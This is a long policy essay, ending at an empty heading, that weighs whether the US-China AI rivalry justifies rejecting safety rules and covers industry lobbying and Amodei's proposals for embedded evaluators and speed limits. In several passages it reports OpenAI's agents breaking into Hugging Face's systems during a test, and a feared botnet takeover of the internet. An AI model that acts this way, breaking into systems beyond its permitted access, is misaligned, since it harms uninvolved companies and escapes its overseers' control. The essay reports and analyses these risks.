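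Somebody still has to test a new weapon design, buy the weapon, build it in large numbers and train people to use it, and AI may speed up those steps much less than the research. China also has nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find and destroy its submarines and missile launchers, but the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect them. If Fearon is right, even a large lead would not let either country dictate terms to the other.

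The economic argument has support in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind on AI it "will fall behind everywhere", from the economy to education. Supporters add that companies and governments will build their systems around the leader's models, which will make its technical choices the standard. But many customers do not choose the most capable model. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune showing that Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, made up 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, more than American models did. American models were still months ahead in performance. China gained that influence because its models were cheap and open, and a rule on testing the most powerful American models would hardly affect those advantages.

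A lead could also make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A country can stop for six months and still be ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

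This is a good reason to want a lead, and it appeals to people who fear AI as well as people who fear China. But it works only if somebody eventually gives up some of the lead to make AI safer, which can't happen if every proposal to slow down is rejected because it would shrink the lead. The current administration shows little sign of planning to make that trade. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

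Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to give Washington bargaining power. Washington could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting international safety rules, and China would have reason to accept because it could not catch up. Rendall and colleagues object that China might act before the lead became that large, since states have started wars out of fear that a rival was about to become unbeatable. They think a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres is unlikely, but they worry that an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

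### Promises about software

Hawks, as people who favour a hard line on China are often called, argue that even if both countries would be safer going slowly, neither could trust the other to keep an agreement to do so. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing, and a thief or a government can copy a finished model onto a few drives. Software is also easier to hide than germ weapons, and the Soviet Union hid a huge germ weapons programme after promising to have none.

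The temptation to cheat also grows with the value of the lead. Amodei accepts this, even though he wants to slow the industry down. As Kumari explains, he argues that a deal with China would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating could not give one side an overwhelming military advantage. He thinks a broad agreement to slow development would be much harder to reach, because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

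This is a serious objection to an unverified treaty, and it explains why many hawks would rather rely on being ahead. It does not apply to rules for American companies, because American inspectors can visit American data centres whatever China does.

### Who would be worse off?

Premise 4 is that it is worse if China leads. The usual reason is that China is a one-party state that would use advanced AI for surveillance and repression. Even a dictatorship now needs many thousands of people to read messages, follow suspects and break up protests, and some of them may refuse. AI could do much of this work without that risk. Aschenbrenner feared that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues, who disagree with him about nearly everything else, call this fear reasonable.

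The people most exposed to this danger live in China, though, and an American lead would do little for them. The Chinese government could watch its own citizens well enough with AI that is months behind the best. To protect them, the United States would need a lead large enough to change how China is governed, and pursuing that is far more dangerous than staying ahead.

Who leads could matter a great deal to Taiwan and China's other neighbours, since a military advantage might tempt Beijing to use force. Americans would be safer from invasion than those neighbours, but they could lose money and influence and would have to worry about Chinese cyberattacks. Many other countries would depend on a foreign supplier whichever side led. Some might prefer an American supplier because they trust American courts or already rely on American troops, while others might prefer a Chinese model that they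 could run on their own computers, where Beijing could not switch it off.

In each case the harm depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent would suddenly stop mattering. Hawks have an answer only if AI improves so fast that a small advantage soon becomes a huge one.

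Critics also question whether an American monopoly would be safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that it could empower a dictator at home as easily as it could keep one out. In reply, a columnist in Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* notes that the American constitutional system has lasted 238 years, and asks how many times China has changed its form of government since it began. Recent events give the columnist some support. A federal judge ruled that the administration acted illegally when it barred Anthropic from government work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, and in November voters took both houses of Congress away from Trump's party, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). No court or election in China can restrain Xi in this way. But American presidents have always needed soldiers and officials to carry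 out their orders, so the constitution's record cannot show how well it would hold if machines could carry them out instead.

A long Chinese lead in very powerful AI would probably be worse for the United States and its allies than an American one. A Chinese lead of a few months in ordinary AI would be a much smaller loss, and countries accept losses like that in other industries.

### If nobody can control the system

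All of this assumes that the leader controls its AI. If the main danger is that a superintelligent system escapes human control, it matters much less who built it, because the system would not be working for Beijing or Washington. Rendall and colleagues think such a loss of control could end in human extinction. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

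That attitude determines how much extra risk of Chinese leadership is worth accepting for a safety rule. Suppose losing control of AI would be twice as bad as China leading and keeping its AI under control. Then a rule that lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point is worth having if it raises the chance of Chinese leadership by less than two points. Someone who thinks losing control is ten times as bad should accept an increase of up to ten points. Only someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, or Chinese leadership is worse, has no reason to accept a one-point increase in the chance of Chinese leadership in exchange for a one-point reduction in the chance of losing control.

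The hawks' best reply is that the rule might not make losing control of AI less likely. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies overtake them, the accident may happen in China instead. A Chinese company or official could hide the early signs, as the Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and China has no free press to expose the cover-up. On this view, the United States has to stay ahead because it is the more careful country.

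The reply depends on Chinese developers being more careless than American ones, and there is little evidence for that. China's ruling party is so concerned with keeping power that it has its own reasons to fear AI that won't obey, and it can close a company down faster than an American regulator can. The worst known loss of control so far happened at an American company, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. The leading developer has the most capable models, so it tends to meet new dangers first. A Chinese company might not have handled the same models any better, but leading in AI doesn't guarantee control over it.

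The hawkish case is most persuasive if AI will soon improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes decisive, but that is also when AI would be hardest to control. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still be in charge of an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. If progress is slower, AI would be easier to control, but the lead would matter less.

Some hawks accept this and still want a hard line. Jeremie Harris, a physicist and national-security consultant, believes superintelligence could soon compete with humans for control of the planet. He wants the United States to force outside monitoring on China and to threaten severe reprisals if it trains dangerous systems, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Jensen Huang Caper*. He shares other hawks' distrust of Beijing but would use American power to stop both countries from building the most dangerous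 AI.

A gentler option would be to share safety methods. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet weapon that was stolen or set off by accident threatened Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment in the same way. A hawk could accept this without giving up any of the lead, provided the methods did not also help China build more capable models.

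### Guardrails but no pause

Many people who make the strategic case accept some regulation. On 8 November Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but added that he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump also said he would work with Democrats on AI safety. When the interviewer mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed.

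This was milder than his position in September, when he called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. He still told CBS that China had no guardrails, although China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for security assessment since 2023.

His officials have also allowed for some restraint. Vance said in September that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", and Johnson accepted some safety measures while rejecting a moratorium. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would compete on AI but also set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*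 reported in September that some administration officials had pushed for stronger safety measures while others had warned that regulation would stifle innovation.

Commentators have taken the same middle position. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) praises the White House accord of September, in which leading AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, partly because the accord avoids a complete halt while China continues. The article goes further than most opponents of a pause by calling on companies to stop racing to build AI that improves itself and to devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to customers and researchers.

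Trump's phrase about "a deep second position" lets this milder view be applied to a given rule by asking whether the United States would lose its lead because of it. An indefinite halt fails this test if China keeps going, while rules that slowed American companies by 3 per cent would pass easily, since they would take more than fifteen years to use up a lead of six or seven months. But supporters of the milder view have not yet had to say which binding rules they would accept. As Lautier points out, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the federal law that is supposed to replace them does not yet exist.

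## The case that the race is a story that serves those who tell it

Another group of critics argues that much of the race with China, which hawks treat as a fact that policy has to fit, is a story told mostly by people who build, sell or invest in AI. They say these people have used the story to fend off regulation and win public money. Most of the critics accept that the United States and China compete in AI, but deny that this competition is the winner-takes-all race that Vance and Aschenbrenner describe.

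Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early academic version of this criticism in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which separates three dangers. The first is that talk of a race can crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI, even if nobody is racing. The second is that an actual race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, whoever is ahead. The third is that the winner, American or not, would have enormous power that nobody could check.

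They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. They accepted that the rhetoric about a race partly reflected real changes, including national plans like China's and competition between companies for scarce researchers.

### A race between American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he wrote, and the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between US companies.

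He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the same case in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They noted that American AI companies cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted material. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, likewise told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan's claim depends on evidence from China, but American companies could be using the threat to get what they want even if Chinese policymakers were pursuing AGI.

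If the fastest developers are all American, Congress has more power over the race than the China argument suggests. OpenAI might refuse to slow down alone for fear that Anthropic or Google would pass it, but a federal rule would slow all three at once. A company that mainly fears its American rivals therefore has a reason to want such a rule. All three could still lose ground to Chinese developers, but a company that cites this risk against the rule needs evidence about how quickly Chinese developers would catch up without American progress to follow.

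### What the companies asked for

*Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from the AI Now Institute, lists dozens of occasions between November 2017 and September 2023 when executives, officials and commentators described technology as a contest with China. AI Now is a research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The timeline starts with a speech in which Eric Schmidt predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025. Schmidt was wrong about 2025 if ChinaTalk is right that China is still months behind.

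Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. When it closed in October 2021, he and its director started a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same stated goals. The project recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI without clearly explaining what those were, according to the AI Now Institute.

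Much of the early lobbying concerned antitrust law. In April 2018 a photographer captured the notes Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing. They included a prepared answer about breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people were also worried about powerful Chinese companies, and that nobody was going to break those up. In September 2021 twelve former security officials wrote that new antitrust laws would help China take the lead in technology. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

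Other lobbyists used the China argument against privacy legislation. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive during a "global race with China" in AI. But China had passed new data-protection laws of its own and was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its antitrust rules. AI Now claims only that Chinese companies do not have the unlimited access to data that American lobbyists described, not that China enforces its privacy laws well.

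Companies used the China argument against privacy and merger rules, even though those rules have at most an indirect effect on who builds the most capable AI. This is a reason to be careful when the same companies use the argument against safety rules.

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, updates this account and examines technology companies' part in the race narrative. Lu described much of its evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America "must win the AI war". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

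The table gives some of the cases that Transformer describes.

| Speaker | Claim about the rivalry | What the speaker wanted or received |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion |
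| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | No compulsory safety testing in California |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over "autocratic" Chinese AI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
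| Nvidia, a chip maker | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

These speakers all stood to gain from what they recommended, but that does not prove that they were insincere or that their arguments got them the money. AI Now's timeline puts Wang's testimony to Congress in July 2023, the year after Scale's deal, so the testimony cannot have won the deal. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but a military that saw uses for AI would have wanted some of that increase anyway.

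The most damaging case concerns OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. This is much stronger evidence than a list of contracts because someone with access to intelligence considered the claim and did not believe it. It is still one official's opinion of one company.

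In the last two rows of the table, each company describes the rivalry in a way that supports the policy it would profit from. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports, while Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

### How often people called it a race

A timeline of quotations cannot show how common the race framing was, because its compilers looked for examples of it. *Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for any description of AI as a competition, whether an arms race, a new Cold War, a "battle for talent" or a rivalry between two companies. It then recorded whether the writer or speaker used the description to explain events, to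 call for change or to criticise the idea of a race itself.

The number of articles that used the language of competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of them used the language to explain events, although a growing share criticised it or used it to call for change. The people who used it to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad.

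These results weaken the claim that the race framing took over discussion of AI in those years. They also show that American companies were not alone in promoting it. The 2015 peak came two years before China published its AI plan, so writers at the time were probably often describing other rivalries. But the study's definition was too broad to show how common the US-China story was, and the study ended three years before ChatGPT made AI a much bigger political subject. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that winner-takes-all thinking about China has since captured policymakers and most think tanks in Washington. That is one essayist's judgement, though the speeches of Trump and his officials make it plausible for the White House.

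### Three promises about deregulation

Even if the race is real, dropping safety rules might not help anyone win it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing and asks whether deregulation would make either of them safer. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks its supporters make three false promises.

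They promise, first, that a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI methods spread too quickly for that. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A hawk could reply that a shrinking lead is even more important not to waste, but if it shrinks because followers copy the leader, the United States could also copy China if it fell behind. Arbel and Tokson describe a similar case in 2025, when Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its reasoning model.

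Another promise is that fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules can speed up development, since companies and investors know what the law requires and who will be liable. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He also cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is good evidence that rules can do little harm to competitiveness, but weaker evidence that safety rules would make AI companies faster. Emissions standards directly rewarded the product that Tesla sold, whereas a testing requirement does not create demand for more capable AI.

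The final promise is greater national security. Abiri answers it using three periods taken from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, AI that helps small groups make biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody can control in the long term. He argues that regulation would limit these dangers, so a country that drops it makes itself less safe, and if its rival does the same, both are exposed.

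Abiri's answer works better for some rules than for others. He recommends that DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would make a biological attack in America harder whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model. A rule that American models must refuse to help with biological weapons would do less if the attacker could download an equally capable Chinese model.

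### No finish line

If AI has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, it is hard to say how anyone could win the race. In the space race, everyone could agree that the first country to put people on the Moon had won. An army with better AI than its rival still has to keep improving, because the rival will keep developing its own. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest, destruction or threats of annihilation, and that officials who want that should say so openly and let the public debate it.

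People who talk about winning the race also disagree about what winning would mean. According to Transformer, important officials under President Joe Biden feared that China would get to AGI first. Under Trump, David Sacks said winning meant that the world would run on American rather than Chinese technology. Getting to AGI first is a reason to keep advanced chips away from China, but Sacks used his definition to argue that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips.

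Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, and only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn on the job, whereas AI methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. But AI companies need those advanced chips, so the American side could keep an advantage in computing power for much longer than one in methods.

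The objection also creates a problem for the critics, because if nobody can win, there is little reason to fear the third danger that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described. A critic can consistently hold both views by saying that a permanent victory is unlikely but would be terrible, and many hawks think the same about a Chinese one.

### Prejudice about China

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge researcher, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that talk of an AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese racism. She connects this talk to the old "Yellow Peril" stories, in which Asia threatened to overrun the West, and to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that civilisations are bound to clash. In such accounts China is alien and menacing by nature, which makes American military AI look like a necessary defence.

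AI Now's timeline has clear examples. In 2019 the journalist Craig Smith claimed that Chinese AI developers faced little resistance to their use of people's data, partly because of "Confucian culture". In 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, said his country's approach to military AI was more ethical than its adversaries' because America was a "Judeo-Christian society". Smith's claim does not fit the evidence well, since Chinese consumers and workers have protested against facial recognition in public places and housing estates.

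McInerney's criticism weakens premise 1 when people defend it by appealing to Chinese culture. An argument that China would never limit AI needs evidence about the decisions of its leaders and companies. The criticism does not apply to someone who fears the Communist Party because it censors and spies on its citizens, since that person is judging a government by what it does.

### Can a self-serving claim be true?

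Defenders of the race framing can reply that a claim can suit the speaker and still be true, as one could also say of Zuboff's interviews. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after writing that the free world's survival depended on beating China, and Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have invested in what he believed. Transformer accepts that some people who tell the story are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

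Many officials with no AI products to sell also believe in the race. In July 2023 the directors of the FBI and the CIA both warned about China and AI. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. These conversations were not entirely private, since the officials were speaking to reporters, but the reporters found them blunter than the team's public statements. The officials' beliefs were not wholly independent of the industry, because Schmidt's commission of mostly industry insiders had helped shape policy. Security agencies also have budgets to defend. Even so, it is hard to explain all of this as a sales campaign.

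Biden's record is also evidence that someone can believe in the race and still regulate. In July 2021 he signed an order that rejected the lobbyists' claim that America had to leave its large technology companies alone so they could compete with foreign ones. The order called for more competition between firms. He later required AI companies to report on safety and restricted China's access to advanced chips.

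The critics have interests too, and if funding were enough to discredit an argument, it would also discredit theirs. AI Now wants stronger regulation of large technology companies, and Ó hÉigeartaigh researches the risks and governance of AI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded OpenAI and two of the research organisations that, according to Transformer, helped persuade Biden's team that the race was real. Lu discloses this in the article.

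"Fiction" is therefore too strong a word for the whole rivalry, and some critics agree. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. The critics have a stronger case when they say that this belief is uncertain and that companies have used it to oppose rules that would hardly affect who gets there first. Companies that tell legislators a safety rule would give China the lead should be able to say how many months the rule would delay them, since they know better than anyone how long their own tests take.

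## The case for restraint on conditions

Some people accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI, and that it matters who is ahead, but deny that this makes restraint futile. They favour conditional restraint, in which American companies slow down for as long as they can without losing the lead, or for as long as China slows down too.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors, through international coordination. They wanted the means to slow down, not necessarily an immediate slowdown. The signers knew the industry from the inside and were asking for limits on their own employers. But signing a letter takes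 little effort, and this one doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now wanted the industry to slow down. He had seen little point in a pause when campaigners demanded one in 2023, because the models of that time could barely deceive anyone or attack a computer network. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

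By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and two developments had convinced Amodei that they needed more time. AI was improving much faster, mainly because it had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

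His plan starts with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman then promised OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

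The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They would need their governments' help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Like a federal rule, such a deal would slow rival American companies at the same time, and it would not require China's consent.

Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes the plan's four levels of agreement with China, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A more ambitious level would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The highest would be a complete pause, which Amodei thinks unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

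In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make some of this compulsory. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and partly because he believes careful developers can make it safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts the second point more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example.

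### Spending the lead

Bauschard explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. Amodei therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to TechRadar. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he would take to protect the lead, which are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, guard American models against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

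The chip controls are the oldest part of the plan. In January 2026, Amodei already argued that limiting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of leading models and partly credits export controls for democracies' large advantage in it.

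Amodei needs the controls because he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, and ChinaTalk puts the present American lead at only six to seven months. Suppose American companies are 18 months away from a dangerous level of capability and Chinese companies are 24 months away. If the Chinese companies keep their pace, the Americans can take six extra months before China catches up. If a chip shortage slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, the Chinese companies would need 32 months, and the Americans could take 14 extra months.

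The slowdown of a quarter is only an illustration, but it helps answer an objection in The New Indian Express that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. If American companies took 24 months in this example and Chinese companies took 32, the Americans would slow down by six months but increase their lead from six months to eight. That works only if the controls slow China. If they don't, and there is no agreement with China, American companies could gain only about half a year.

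### A danger that winner and loser share

Amodei sees a lead as a way to make room for safety. Rendall and colleagues worry more about the pursuit of one. They argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the risks of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

An AI race could lead to war partly because it would make military strength harder to judge. Governments can count an enemy's planes and missiles but can't measure what its AI can do, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Armies would also be under pressure to speed up decisions in a crisis by letting AI make them, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons.

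The race makes losing control of AI more likely because a developer who ignores safety can move faster. It also gives researchers less time to work on alignment, leads companies and governments to keep more secrets, and makes it harder for American and Chinese experts to work together. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Those answers are guesses, but they come from people who know the technology.

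Two of the three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not even in a racer's own interest. They doubted that the winner would be able to dominate the loser, and thought that cooperation could bring most of the same benefits with much less risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Katzke and Futerman, instead accepted the hawks' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that the larger this advantage is, the more dangerous it is to race. China would have a strong reason to stop the United States from gaining it, by force if necessary. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would also be very hard to control, and a president who did control it could use it against American democracy.

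On this argument, a prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game. The earlier dilemma gave a country 5 for racing ahead of a restrained rival, 4 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose there is also a risk of a disaster worth −15 to each country, whichever of them causes it, and that its chance is 10 per cent if either races and zero if neither does. Racing ahead of a restrained rival is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way.

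| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | −1.5 |
| **We race** | 3 | 0.3 |

If the rival holds back, we now do better by holding back too. With these numbers, that is true for any chance of disaster above 5 per cent. But if the rival races, we should still race, because holding back would not protect us from a disaster the rival caused. Even then, we would do better to hold back if our joining the race raised the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to more than about 21 per cent.

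A shared danger has this effect only on governments that believe in it. If China's leaders put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent, racing ahead of a restrained America would be worth 4.6 to them, so they would race. The New Indian Express describes a more elaborate model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. Chip controls might still gain time, as the arithmetic of the lead suggests, but they would not give China a reason to stop. Evidence of accidents might give it one, but by the newspaper's count Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

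### What inspectors could count

Even if both governments feared the same disaster, each would want to know that the other was keeping its promises. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance.

An AI agreement could likewise begin with what is easiest to see. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record where each chip goes and send inspectors to count them. Two countries could agree to declare their largest sites, limit the number of chips at each, or shut some down. Inspectors could confirm a shutdown fairly easily,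 since an idle data centre draws little power and gives off little heat.

Hawks are right that it is much harder to check what a working data centre is doing. Amodei compares his speed limit on self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built a way to measure the speed of AI research. A company could also develop better training methods in experiments too small to attract attention. Evaluators inside a company could see much more, which is why Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise verifiable. An agreement with China would require Beijing to let evaluators into Chinese companies and Washington to accept something similar, and both would worry about spies.

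Any limit on chips will also weaken over time, as Bostrom's conjecture implies. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would need less inspection, because neither government would gain a decisive advantage by secretly letting its chatbots help terrorists make them. For more ambitious agreements, IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The United States would concede nothing by preparing, even if no agreement followed.

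### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. According to The New Indian Express, he insisted that the United States stay ahead, called fear of AI a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The first objection overlooks the proposal's condition, because Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead. They disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify giving up part of that lead.

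The economist George Stigler gave a well-known answer to Trump's question about business in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, where he argued that industries usually obtain regulation and use it for their own benefit. If governments required a safety certificate for every model above a certain level, the companies already above it could find it easier to stay ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

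Some evidence does not fit this suspicion. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company can't easily capture a government that is punishing it. Elon Musk endorsed the proposal even though his company was behind the leaders. In August he had helped persuade Trump to drop a plan for an industry regulator by arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. His endorsement is weak evidence, though. As The New Indian Express observes, none of the executives who supported Amodei said how fast they thought AI should advance, so their support committed them to nothing.

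David Sacks objects that the two leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that their liability for damage already makes them careful. OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. But each company still risks being overtaken if it stops alone, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that had not chosen to use them. Customers can't prevent such harm by avoiding unreliable products. The victims can sue, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for a disaster as large as the one Amodei describes.

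A better objection concerns enforcement. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic contracts its evaluators voluntarily and keeps a limited power to redact what they publish. Sacks says that METR, the testing organisation Amodei names as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary evaluation, and they also support passing a law, which Amodei asked for in November.

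### The Chinese reading

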